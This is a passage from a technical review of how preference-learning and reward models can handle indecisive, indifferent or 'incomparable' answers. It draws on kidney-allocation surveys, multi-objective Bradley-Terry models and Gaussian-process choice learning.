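No one seems to have repeated the second survey with new participants. The closest successor, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), shares an author with the original study. It turns the causes of indecision into answers, replacing "flip a coin" with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". But only language models answered these versions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely gave an undecided answer under any wording, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human answers would be more useful because they could show whether the reasons people give match the indecision models that fit their choices, which McElfresh and colleagues listed as an open question in 2021.

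Dickerson and colleagues also trained four small language models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people in the second survey's coin-flip group, then tested them on each person's other 10 answers. The best model predicted 66 per cent of the test answers correctly, up from 45 per cent before training. A simple decision tree predicted 64 per cent correctly. The trained language models learned to predict coin flips, but they missed more than three quarters of the ones people had asked for, and most of the ones they predicted were on questions where the person had chosen a patient. This was partly because the models were given information about the two patients but not about who was answering, so they couldn't learn that some people ask for coin flips much more often than others.

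*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) applies the both-bad formula to chatbots. Labellers can reject all the replies, and rejection has a fixed score of 0. The probability of choosing a reply with reward $r$ is then $e^{r}$ times the probability of rejecting them all, so rewards show whether a reply is acceptable ($r > 0$) as well as how it compares with the others. The standard for acceptability can vary with the user's message, since a factual question may call for a stricter standard than a request for a poem.

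This helps with a common technique in which a chatbot writes many replies and sends the one with the highest reward. With an ordinary reward model, the chatbot sends a reply even if all of them are poor. Rho and Lee's system writes replies in small batches, stops when one is good enough, and can send nothing if none is. In their test on film reviews, it let through 70 per cent fewer unacceptable replies than the usual method. Annotators for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could choose the label "neither response is valid", but its developers removed those comparisons before training.

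A fixed threshold suits people who reject options for being poor, but not people who find the options acceptable and hard to choose between. Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit*, proposes a model for the second situation, in which the appeal of opting out depends on everything on the menu. Each option has a positive value, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total value, raised to a power $p$ greater than 1:

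$$P(\text{choose } a)=\left(\frac{v_a}{\sum_b v_b}\right)^{p}$$

These chances add up to less than one whenever there are two or more options, and the remainder is the chance of opting out. If there is only one option, the person always chooses it. With $p=2$ and options worth 10 and 0.1, a person opts out 2 per cent of the time. Adding an option worth 9.9 raises this to about 50 per cent, because two options are now close in value. Then adding one worth 100 lowers it to 29 per cent.

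For pairwise comparisons, however, the model with $p=2$ is the same as Davidson's model with a tie weight of 2 and strengths equal to the squares of the values. It predicts that undecided answers are most likely when two options are equally good. Gerasimou presents it as a model of difficult choices, such as a patient's choice between an effective treatment with severe side effects and a milder one that works less often. But the model gives each treatment a single number, so it can represent that difficulty only as closeness in value.

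## Indecision as conflict among a person's own priorities

Flanigan and Si replace the single number for each option with a separate value for each of a person's priorities, such as gaining the most years of life or helping patients with children. Each priority on its own satisfies completeness, so indecision arises only when the person has to combine them. McElfresh and colleagues wrote a separate formula for each cause of indecision, whereas Flanigan and Si derive both indifference and conflict from the same two quantities.

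### Strength and direction

Suppose a person compares options A and B. For each priority $j$, let $\delta_j$ be the amount by which A is better than B, from −1 to 1, and let $w_j$ be the priority's weight, with all the weights adding up to one. The model adds up the evidence for each side separately:

$$E_A=\sum_{\delta_j>0}w_j\,\delta_j\qquad E_B=\sum_{\delta_j<0}w_j\,|\delta_j|$$

The total strength of the evidence is $T=E_A+E_B$, and its net direction is $N=E_A-E_B$. If $T$ is below the strength threshold $\tau_s$, the person is indifferent. If $T\geq\tau_s$ and $|N|\geq\tau_d T$, where $\tau_d$ is a second threshold, the person prefers the option with more evidence. Otherwise the person is in conflict.

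With two equally weighted priorities and both thresholds at 0.25, three pairs of options come out as follows.

| Gap on first priority | Gap on second priority | Total strength | Net direction | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| +0.8 | −0.7 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| +0.8 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Prefers A |
| +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.035 | 0.015 | Indifference |

In the first row, the person would choose only if the net direction reached 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. In the last row, the total strength is far below 0.25.

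With a direction threshold of 0.25, a person chooses a side only if it has at least five thirds as much evidence as the other. Because this is a ratio, doubling the stakes on both sides doesn't resolve a conflict, whereas in Rao and Kupper's model doubling every gap makes a tie less likely. Shrinking the stakes eventually turns conflict into indifference. For example, a person may be conflicted about a trolley choice that involves their mother but indifferent about one that involves a sandwich.

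The model can also reproduce the career example, in which people prefer a better-paid legal career, A+, to the original one, A, but can't choose between either of them and philosophy, B. Suppose pay is worth 0.45 in A, 1 in A+ and 0 in B, while fulfilment is worth 0.7 in B and 0 in both legal careers. With equal weights, A+ beats A because only pay differs, and the weighted gap of 0.275 is above the strength threshold. When B is compared with A, the evidence is 0.35 for B and 0.225 for A. When B is compared with A+, it is 0.35 for B and 0.5 for A+. In both comparisons, neither side reaches five thirds of the other, so the person is in conflict.

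The raise has to be large, though. A raise worth 0.1 creates a weighted gap of only 0.05, so the model would classify the person as indifferent between the two legal careers, even though one pays more and is otherwise no worse. "Indifference" here is broader than in the small-improvement test because it includes differences too small for the person to care about.

Real answers vary, so the model adds noise. When the total strength is above its threshold, the chance of choosing A is

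$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(N-\tau_d T)}}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent answers. The chance of choosing B has the same form with $-N$ in place of $N$, and the remainder is the chance of reporting conflict. With $\beta=10$, the value in Flanigan and Si's simulations, the person in the first row reports conflict 71 per cent of the time, chooses A 20 per cent and chooses B 9 per cent.

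This is Rao and Kupper's formula with a threshold that grows with the strength of the reasons. A pair with strong reasons on both sides can therefore get more undecided answers than a closer pair with weak ones. The chance of an undecided answer is 74 per cent at a total strength of 0.9 and a net direction of 0.1, but 34 per cent at a total strength of 0.3 and a net direction of 0.05. This pattern, which models with a single threshold can't produce, might help explain why some fairly one-sided kidney questions got so many coin flips.

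If both thresholds are 0, nobody is undecided, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of gaps. The person in the first row would then choose A 62 per cent of the time. The standard model is therefore a special case, for people who can always resolve conflicts among their priorities and whose priorities apply to each decision separately.

The model leaves out several other reasons for abstaining. It depends only on the gaps between options, so it makes the same prediction for two excellent options as for two terrible ones with the same gaps. It also doesn't account for people who abstain because they want a fair lottery or don't want to be responsible for the outcome.

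### Why an undecided answer narrows the estimate

A program that learns a person's preferences in this model has to estimate the weights. Suppose there are two priorities, the first with an unknown weight $w$ and the second with weight $1-w$. The person sees the pair with gaps of +0.8 and −0.7. Ignoring noise, the person reports conflict when neither side has five thirds of the other's evidence:

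$$\frac35<\frac{0.8\,w}{0.7\,(1-w)}<\frac53$$

This holds when $w$ is between about 0.34 and 0.59. Choosing A shows that $w$ is above 0.59, and choosing B shows that it is below 0.34. The undecided answer leaves the narrowest range because it rules out weights at both ends. If the person must choose and follows the weighted sum, choosing A shows only that $w$ is above 0.47, and choosing B that it is below. If all weights are equally likely beforehand, the three-way question yields about 1.56 bits of information on average, and the forced question about 1 bit.

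A second question can narrow the range much further. If its gaps are +0.4 and −0.9, conflict means $w$ is between 0.57 and 0.79. Someone whose weight is 0.58 would be undecided on both questions, and the two answers would place the weight between 0.574 and 0.593. Forced answers to the same questions would place it between 0.47 and 0.69. The advantage isn't guaranteed. Someone whose weight is 0.5 would be undecided on the first question but choose B on the second, which leaves a range of 0.34 to 0.57, about as wide as the range from forced answers.

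Indifference can be informative too. If the gaps are +0.8 and −0.05, an indifferent answer means that $w$ is below about 0.27, because a larger $w$ would raise the total strength above 0.25. But an indifferent answer to the pair with gaps of +0.05 and −0.02 gives no information about the weights, because the total strength is below 0.25 for any weights.

All these inferences depend on the thresholds. If a person needs one side to have four times as much evidence as the other before choosing (a direction threshold of 0.6), conflict on the first pair narrows $w$ only to between 0.18 and 0.78. The program therefore has to use the person's other answers to estimate how easily they decide.

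The inferences also depend on why the person was undecided. If someone gives the first priority a weight of 0.9 but asks for a coin flip because a lottery seems fairer, the program would rule out the true weight and infer one between 0.34 and 0.59.

### Signs of indecision in interviews

Some evidence that people feel torn between priorities comes from interviews about kidney patients. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the US public to choose between patients in three pairs and explain their reasoning aloud. The researchers built the first pair so that two features the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two were pairs on which many people had changed their answers in the study by Boerstler and colleagues.

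In the third pair, patient A had one dependant and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependants and would gain 20. Twelve participants chose A and eight chose B. One participant who chose A reasoned that 10 years could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts for five markers of indecision: saying the choice was hard, changing one's mind mid-sentence, going back and forth between the patients, hedging at length, and expressing discomfort at having to choose. They coded the transcripts by hand and also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, code them. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one marker, and eight showed markers on at least two of the three pairs, so between 26 and 34 of the 60 comparisons had markers.

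Keswani and colleagues counted only six participants who expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments. The difference between this count and the figure of 18 in 20 probably comes from how broad the markers are. Phrases such as "probably" and "I guess" can count as hedging, and people who explain a decision aloud often discuss both sides even when they find it easy. The researchers also chose hard pairs, so the figure of 18 in 20 doesn't show how common indecision is in ordinary comparisons.

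The markers don't show what caused the indecision either. Four participants said they needed more information about the patients, and one of them had given each patient points and found them equal. The interviews are good evidence that people can be undecided while giving a definite answer, but weaker evidence that conflict between priorities is the usual cause of indecision.

To reach an answer in hard cases, eight participants relied on one prominent feature, while four added up points for each patient. One of the eight described being "in a spot of indecisiveness" over the third pair and chose the patient who would live longer. Another thought that the pluses and minuses cancelled out and chose the other patient, who had waited longer.

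### How forced answers distort the weights

Flanigan and Si used simulated people to test how much such habits matter. Each decision involved five candidates who differed in five features, with values drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each person had one priority per feature. The researchers drew 40 sets of weights, and for each set a program had the simulated person compare pairs of candidates. For each comparison, the program drew 50 random pairs and used the one whose answer it predicted would be most informative. It stopped when its estimates settled.

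Both thresholds were 0.25. The program assumed the Bradley-Terry model and accepted only forced answers. The simulated people answered as the program assumed when they had a preference, and followed one of four rules when they were undecided. In the ideal case, they answered according to the weighted sum of gaps plus noise, and the program learned their weights with negligible error. Under the other three rules, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority that favoured either candidate, or chose the candidate most like themselves.

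These three habits produced weight errors of 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. The table shows how much value the resulting decisions lost. The average loss is given as a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest possible difference.

| What people do when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---:|---:|
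| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because the best of five random candidates is usually far enough ahead that moderate errors in the weights don't change the choice.

When people followed their most important priority, the program gave that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. As a worst case, suppose the true weights on two priorities are 0.6 and 0.4, but the program learns 0.73 and 0.27. Candidate A is better than candidate B by 1 on the second priority and worse by 0.37 on the first. The program scores the two equally and may choose either. By the true weights, A is better by 0.18, so choosing B loses 18 per cent of the largest possible difference between candidates.

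Choosing the most similar candidate did the most damage because it introduced considerations unrelated to the person's priorities. In 35 of 40 runs, the learned weights shifted towards features on which the simulated person scored highly. Similarly, if older respondents in a real survey favoured older patients whenever they couldn't decide, a program would infer that they valued age.

The rule closest to what the interviewees did is to follow the most important priority. It also fits the answers people gave when forced to choose between two patients who differ only by one drink a week, since they had no other difference to go on.

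However, the simulated rule may make forced choice look better than it is. Some interviewees said they would use a feature such as the number of dependants only to break ties. If people fall back on a minor feature when they are stuck, a program will give that feature too much weight. The typical simulated person also cared mostly about one or two of the five features, so following their top priority was nearly the same as following all of them.

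### Learning from undecided answers

In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si compared four programs that each asked 100 questions. The first received ideal forced answers, without any of the distorting habits. The second let people report indecision but discarded those answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the rest. The third learned from a single "undecided" option, and the fourth learned from separate options for conflict and indifference. The table gives results with both thresholds at 0.4. The weight error is the sum of the absolute errors in the five weights, which can be at most 2.

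| Treatment | Weight error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate answers for conflict and indifference | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Undecided answers dropped | 0.34 | 1.8% |

With separate answers, the weight error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, a realistic number to ask one person. The 40 questions in the second kidney survey would have been more than enough. At thresholds of 0.6, the error after 100 questions was 0.62 when the program dropped undecided answers and 0.012 when it used them. Ideal forced answers did better only at the most extreme thresholds, where the simulated people could hardly decide anything.

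The comparison with ideal forced answers suggests that undecided answers contain information that forced answers lack, because the program learning from forced answers had the right model and complete data. The calculation with two priorities also shows this. The other result, that using undecided answers works better than discarding them, is unsurprising.

Separating conflict from indifference made almost no difference, probably because the program already had data on how the candidates differed on every feature. If they barely differed, an undecided answer had to mean indifference, and if each was much better than the other on some features, it probably meant conflict. A program comparing two chatbot replies doesn't have such a list of features, so data on which kind of indecision a person has might help it more.

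Flanigan and Si also relaxed two assumptions. A program that had to learn the thresholds along with the weights did nearly as well as one that was given them. A program that wasn't given the shape of the noise learned as quickly as before, but the other two treatments did worse without that information.

Even so, the size of the advantage probably wouldn't carry over to real people, partly because the simulated people were undecided so often. With thresholds of 0.4, someone who cares about only one feature would be indifferent on 64 per cent of random pairs, while people in the first kidney survey asked for a coin flip about 30 per cent of the time. The 0.4 setting therefore represents people much less decisive than those in the survey, although Flanigan and Si describe it as intermediate.

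Another reason is that the simulations put no noise on the boundary of indifference. The simulated person always reported indifference when the total strength of the evidence was even slightly below its threshold, and never did when it was above. A program can exploit this by asking questions near the boundary, where each answer gives perfectly reliable information about the weights. Forced answers to close comparisons are much noisier, since a weighted gap of 0.05 produces a split of 62 to 38. Some of the advantage may come from this unrealistically exact boundary. The test with an unknown noise shape doesn't address this, because it also keeps the boundary exact.

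Dropping undecided answers probably also looked worse than it would in an ordinary dataset because of how the programs chose questions. The program that dropped them chose questions as if every answer would be forced, so it kept asking questions that people couldn't answer, and each one still counted towards the 100. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that undecided answers may be less useful when questions are chosen at random.

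They also point out that real people might choose "undecided" to save effort. A program that treats every such answer as a sign of balanced priorities would learn the wrong weights. The simulations also gave every program the right features and assumed that each feature's influence was proportional to its value. Half of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees didn't treat features that way. One considered whether a patient had any dependants but saw no difference between having one and having two, because losing a parent would be terrible in either case.

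### Priorities about the whole rule

In these simulations, each comparison is independent, so the case for giving a kidney to one patient doesn't depend on who gets the next one. But some priorities concern the overall pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si define priorities as preferences between whole decision rules, and show that forced answers to single comparisons can miss some of them completely.

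Suppose a rule has to allocate two equally valuable goods, one at a time, to Ann or Ben. A person who cares about equality wants each of them to get one. When asked who should get the first good, this person has a reason to choose Ann if Ben will get the second, and an equally strong reason to choose Ben if Ann will. These reasons cancel out, so equality doesn't determine the choice.

Now suppose that the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and helping family a weight of 0.1, and that Ann is a relative. Only the family priority can affect which way the answers lean, so the person leans towards Ann for both goods. A standard method infers that the person cares only about family, and so gives Ann both goods. By the person's own weights, this allocation is worth 0.1, which is close to the worst option, giving both to Ben (0), and far below giving one good to each (0.95).

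More answers of the same kind wouldn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that removing a priority that exactly cancels out changes only how consistent a person's forced answers appear. With $\beta=10$, this person would choose Ann 62 per cent of the time, while someone who cared only about family would choose her 99 per cent. A method that has to estimate the noise from the answers would treat the two people as having the same priorities, with the first answering less carefully.

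The proof assumes that people always choose, so it doesn't cover undecided answers, which might reveal a missing priority. With both thresholds at 0.25, the person in the example wouldn't name a winner. If they averaged over what the rule might do with the other good, they would find almost no evidence either way and be indifferent. If they considered the strongest case for each side, they would find 0.95 for Ann and 0.90 for Ben and be in conflict. A person who cared only about family would choose Ann, so an undecided answer would suggest that family isn't the person's main concern, although it wouldn't identify equality as the missing priority.

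Exact cancellation is a special case. Flanigan and Si demonstrate it for equality, proportional shares, and treating similar people alike, but only in small examples with two decisions. More often, a priority about the whole rule would have some effect on single answers, and a standard method could misread that effect. Suppose a person wants Ann to get 55 per cent of the goods and Ben 45 per cent. Giving Ann the first good improves the rule by 0.6 if Ben gets the second and worsens it by 0.4 if Ann does. On average, this slightly favours Ann, and the same is true of the second good. The person therefore leans towards Ann both times, and the method gives her 100 per cent of the goods. The kidney program always ranked a light drinker above an otherwise identical heavy drinker. This could have been the same mistake if the public had wanted light drinkers to have better odds rather than certain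 priority.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words before estimating the weights. If a person says they care about proportional shares, a program could then interpret their slight lean towards Ann correctly. Priorities that cancel out exactly would still require another kind of question, such as a choice between two complete rules. Turning words into formulas is also difficult. "Save the larger group" could mean doing so as often as possible, or that any exception makes a rule unacceptable, and the person may not have decided which. Flanigan and Si leave the question of how best to elicit such priorities to future studies with real people.

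## Reward models with several objectives and an "incomparable" answer

Flanigan and Si give their program a list of a person's priorities, so it only has to learn the weights. Learning the priorities themselves from people's answers is harder. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* by adding "incomparable" to the answers people can give. Their approach is based on an older theorem about incomplete preferences.

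### Several utilities for one person

In Aumann's 1962 theory, a utility function gives preferred options higher utilities even if the preferences are incomplete. Someone who chooses the option with the highest utility therefore never passes up one they prefer. But Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that such a function turns incomplete preferences into a complete ranking, so we can't tell from it which pairs the person was unable to rank.

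Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, solved this problem by using a set of utility functions, $U$. For any two lotteries $p$ and $q$,

$$p \text{ is at least as good as } q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u]\ge \mathbb{E}_q[u]\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

The theorem still assumes the other standard axioms, which are transitivity, continuity, and independence. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare.

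All four relations between two options follow from this formula. A person prefers $p$ if no function favours $q$ and at least one favours $p$. The person is indifferent if every function gives both the same value, and finds them incomparable if some functions favour $p$ and others favour $q$. In *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, Leonetti (2022) interprets this as unanimity among several complete preferences.

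Aumann's drinker, who couldn't name the exact odds at which she would swap cocoa for a lottery between coffee and tea, is a simple case. Suppose she has two utility functions. Both assign 0 to coffee and 1 to tea, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other 0.6. If the chance of tea is 30 per cent, cocoa has the higher value under both functions. If it is 70 per cent, the lottery does. At 50 per cent, cocoa is worth less than the lottery under one function and more under the other, so she can't choose. Adding a third function that assigns 0.5 to cocoa would change nothing, because it gives the same ranking as the other two whenever their rankings match. Different sets of functions can therefore represent the same preferences, but all such sets become identical once an analyst adds every mixture and rescaling of their functions.

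Several utilities also handle the career example, in which people prefer a better-paid legal career, A+, to the original one, A, but can't choose between philosophy, B, and either legal career. One utility can measure pay and another fulfilment. A+ is better than A on pay and equal on fulfilment, so the person prefers it. B is worse than both legal careers on pay but better on fulfilment, so it is incomparable with both.

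With these two functions, no raise could settle the choice. But the functions in the theorem need not match recognisable priorities. Suppose pay is worth 10 in law (A), fulfilment is worth 10 in B, and neither career offers any of the other quality. If one function gives pay 80 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 20 per cent, the person prefers law once its pay is worth more than 40.

The theorem has limits as a basis for learning. Evren notes that the set of functions may be infinite even when there are only finitely many prizes. A program that maximised only one of the functions, such as fulfilment, would score A and A+ equally and might choose the worse-paid career. Aumann corrected one of his 1962 theorems two years later, and the corrected version holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences. Drago and colleagues work with this simpler case.

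### A model with four answers

Drago and colleagues study reinforcement learning from comparisons of trajectories, which are records of what a system did, such as a driverless car's journey. An expert sees two trajectories, A and B, and can answer "A", "B", "indifferent" or "incomparable". Each trajectory has a utility for each objective, such as speed and safety. The model covers only "incomparable" answers that result from conflict between objectives, though an expert may also give this answer because information is missing or the question is ambiguous.

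Drago and colleagues require a suitable model to behave correctly in three extreme situations:

- If one option is far better on every objective, the likeliest answer is that option.
- If the gaps on all objectives shrink to zero, the likeliest answer is "indifferent".
- If A is far better on some objectives and equally far worse on the rest, the likeliest answer is "incomparable".

Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model meets these requirements by giving each answer a score. Let $\delta_j$ be the utility gap between A and B on objective $j$, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average gap.

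| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A | $\tfrac12\sum_j\delta_j$ |
| B | $-\tfrac12\sum_j\delta_j$ |
| Indifferent | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\sqrt{\sum_j(\delta_j-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta$ |

The probability of each answer is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all four answers. The square root measures how far the gaps spread around their average. The conflict sensitivity, $\gamma$, determines how strongly that spread leads to "incomparable" answers, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the expert's general tendency to answer "indifferent" or "incomparable".

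With one objective, there is no spread. If the analyst also rules out "incomparable" by setting $\beta$ to minus infinity, the model becomes Davidson's model of ties, with a tie weight of $e^{\alpha}$. Ruling out "indifferent" as well, by setting $\alpha$ to minus infinity, leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

The table shows the model's predictions for two objectives with $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$.

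| Gaps | A | B | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (3, −3) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| (0, 0) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| (3, 3) | 88.2% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| (3, 0) | 30.5% | 1.5% | 11.2% | 56.8% |

The gaps in each of the first two rows add up to zero, so a model with a single score has to make the same prediction for both, although one pair involves a sharp conflict and the other involves no difference.

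In the last row, the most likely answer is "incomparable", even though A is better on one objective and no worse on the other. This flaw arises because the score measures whether the gaps differ in size, not whether they point in opposite directions. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, $\gamma$ must be below about 0.71 for a dominant option to be more likely than "incomparable". At $\gamma=0.5$, the chance of "A" in the last row rises to 48.5 per cent and that of "incomparable" falls to 31.3 per cent. The drawback is that the chance of "incomparable" also falls in the first row, to about 70 per cent.

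With four or more objectives, no value of $\gamma$ works. If A is better by 1 on three objectives and worse by 1 on the fourth, the score for A is 1 and the spread is 1.73, so as such gaps grow, "incomparable" wins only if $\gamma$ is above 0.58. If A is better by 1 on one objective and equal on the other three, the score for A is 0.5 and the spread is 0.87, so "A" beats "incomparable" only if $\gamma$ is below 0.58. This is a serious restriction, since Flanigan and Si's simulated people had five priorities each.

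When two objectives conflict, the model works much like Flanigan and Si's, in which a person chooses only if there is sufficiently more evidence for one side than for the other. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=0$, "A" is more likely than "incomparable" only if A's advantage on one objective is at least 5.8 times its disadvantage on the other.

The model can also reproduce the answers in the career example. Suppose pay is worth 40 in A and 50 in A+, fulfilment is worth 45 in B, and $\gamma$ is 0.25. The model then predicts that 95 per cent choose A+ over A and that nearly everyone answers "incomparable" on both pairs that include B. But the summed utilities are 40 for A, 45 for B and 50 for A+, so a program that acted on the sum would still always choose A+ over B. Asking people for a fourth answer only helps if the system then uses the separate utilities.

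### What dropping the undecided answers would lose

In this model, the odds of "A" against "B" depend only on the summed gap, so the decided answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. With enough data, a developer who deleted every undecided answer would still recover the summed utilities, but would learn nothing about where the objectives conflict.

Dropping ties is safe in Davidson's model for the same reason. But if undecided people lean less strongly than decided people, as they seem to have in the first kidney survey, the summed utilities will exaggerate the gaps between options.

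### Why the model is hard to fit

Fitting the model means finding the utilities that minimize the loss, which for each recorded answer is minus the logarithm of its probability. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the utility gap, meaning that it never curves downwards. So if each option's utility is a weighted sum of known features, a program that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss will reach the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss for every answer.

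In the example, an "incomparable" answer adds 0.05 to the loss when the gaps are (3, −3) or (−3, 3), but 1.54 at the midpoint, (0, 0). The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

The general proof follows a line of this kind in both directions. A convex function that levels off at both ends must be constant, so the chance of "incomparable" would be constant along the line. By the same argument, the chances of the other three answers would also be constant, and the chance of "indifferent" would be zero. That contradicts the requirement that "indifferent" be the most likely answer when all the gaps are zero.

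An "incomparable" answer shows that the objectives disagree, but not which of them favours A. A program fitting the model can therefore get this wrong for some answers and get stuck at a local optimum.

Drago and colleagues bound how far the fitted model's predictions can be from the expert's true answer probabilities, assuming that the expert follows the model and that each utility is a weighted sum of known features. At the best fit, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as much data. At a local best fit, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data and grows with the share of "incomparable" answers, which are the ones that reveal conflict between objectives. Because this is only an upper bound, a local best fit may do much better in practice.

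Drago and colleagues give a procedure for two objectives that finds the true best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems. They leave the three-objective case open.

### Different utilities, same answers

Even unlimited data and a perfect fit would not fully determine the utilities. Suppose there are two objectives, the conflict sensitivity is 0.3, and A is better than B by 5 on the first objective and worse by 1 on the second. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0$, the model predicts "A" 58 per cent of the time and "incomparable" 28 per cent. It makes exactly the same predictions if the sensitivity is 0.6 and A is better by 3.5 on the first objective and by 0.5 on the second. The answers alone therefore can't show whether A is worse on one objective or better on both, because higher sensitivity can offset a milder conflict between the objectives.

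The analyst therefore has to fix the sensitivity in advance. Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives and sufficiently varied comparisons, only two ambiguities remain. The comparisons do not determine which objective is which, and they determine the conflict between the objectives only up to a scale factor that depends on the chosen sensitivity.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well, even if the analyst knows the sensitivity. The model's predictions depend only on the sum of the gaps and their spread, and some rotations of the utilities preserve both. For example, gaps of (3, 0, 0) and (2.73, −0.73, 1) have the same sum and spread, but A is worse on the second objective in the second case and isn't worse on any objective in the first. The answers therefore can't show the analyst what the person is torn about, although they always determine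 the summed utility.

These ambiguities affect what a system does. Developers often give each objective a weight and train the system to maximise the weighted sum. Suppose there are two objectives, the expert's true sensitivity is 0.3, and the analyst assumes 0.6. A developer who puts all the weight on the first learned objective will train the system on a 75:25 mix of the true objectives. The resulting behaviour is still Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative improves one objective without worsening the other, but the developer can't reach more one-sided trade-offs.

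Underestimating the sensitivity is worse than overestimating it. If the true sensitivity is 0.6 and the analyst assumes 0.3, the same choice gives the first objective a weight of 1.5 and the second a weight of −0.5. The system would then prefer worse results on the second objective even when the first gained nothing. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend setting the sensitivity at or above an upper limit for its true value, if one is known. With three objectives, even a correct sensitivity guarantees Pareto-optimal behaviour only for weights fairly close to equal, and the guarantee weakens as the weights become more lopsided. For more than three objectives, they describe the guarantees as vacuous.

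### The grid-world illustration

Drago and colleagues illustrate these results with a simulated agent that moves around a five-by-five grid for 20 steps. In the version with two objectives, the agent should reach the bottom-right corner and also stay near the top row. These goals conflict because the agent cannot be in both places at once. A simulated expert compared 5,000 pairs of trajectories, and a program used the answers to estimate each cell's value on each objective. Averaged over ten runs, the estimates closely matched the true values, apart from a constant shift.

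A version with three objectives added obstacles for the agent to avoid. This time the estimates mixed the objectives together. Part of the penalty for being near an obstacle appeared in the estimates for the other two objectives, and the estimates for the top-row objective included a reward for the bottom-right corner. The theorem on rotations predicts this kind of error.

The illustration tests the mathematics under favourable conditions, because the simulated expert answered exactly as the model assumes and the program was given the expert's true conflict sensitivity. Drago and colleagues don't compare the model with simpler ones, so the results don't show how much the "incomparable" answer helps. Asking one person for 5,000 comparisons is also unrealistic, since they would take about 14 hours at ten seconds each. A problem with fewer than 25 cells to value would need less data.

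The study uses no human answers, and existing datasets are a poor substitute because they rarely separate "equally good" from "I can't compare these". Christiano and colleagues' early system did separate "tie" from "can't tell", but contractors also chose "can't tell" for clips they didn't understand. The study's model would wrongly classify those answers as conflict, along with answers from people who wanted a fair lottery or didn't want to be responsible for the outcome. Drago and colleagues leave experts who depart from the model's assumptions to future work.

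### Returning a set of options

Another approach lets people keep several options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a system that learns from the choices, because she may pick at random and give a different answer the next time. She can avoid contradicting herself if she is allowed to return both options.

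*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes how to learn from such answers. A person sees a menu of options and selects those she would accept. When she rejects an option, the program infers that she prefers something else on the menu, although she doesn't have to say what. If she accepts two options, an analyst can infer either that she is indifferent between them or, more generally, that she doesn't prefer either one to the other.

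Eliaz and Ok's test for indecisiveness can distinguish these readings by adding an improved version of one option to the menu. The person names every option she would accept, so nobody has to repeat a question to see whether her choice varies.

A set of utilities can explain a person's choices if she keeps exactly those options that no other option beats on every utility. Benavoli and Azzimonti cite a 1985 result by Hervé Moulin that this is possible exactly when the choices meet three conditions:

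- An option that she keeps from a menu is still one she keeps when the menu gets shorter.
- An option that she keeps from each of two menus is one she keeps when they are combined.
- Removing rejected options from a menu doesn't make her keep fewer of the others.

  It also doesn't make her start keeping an option that she had rejected.

Some people may follow a different rule and keep only the options that are best in at least one respect. Suppose one reply scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. The first rule keeps all three, because no reply beats another on both qualities. The other rule rejects the third, because it has the top score on neither quality. This breaks the condition about combined menus, since the same rule would keep the third reply if it were compared with either of the others alone. The two rules agree on every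 pair of replies, so even complete data on pairs could not show which rule a person follows.

Benavoli and Azzimonti estimate the utilities with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. These typically give similar options similar utilities, and each estimate comes with a measure of its uncertainty. The utilities don't have to be weighted sums of known features, as they do in Drago and colleagues' theorems on fitting. The basic method is slow on large datasets because its running time grows with the cube of the number of data points, but approximations can make it much faster.

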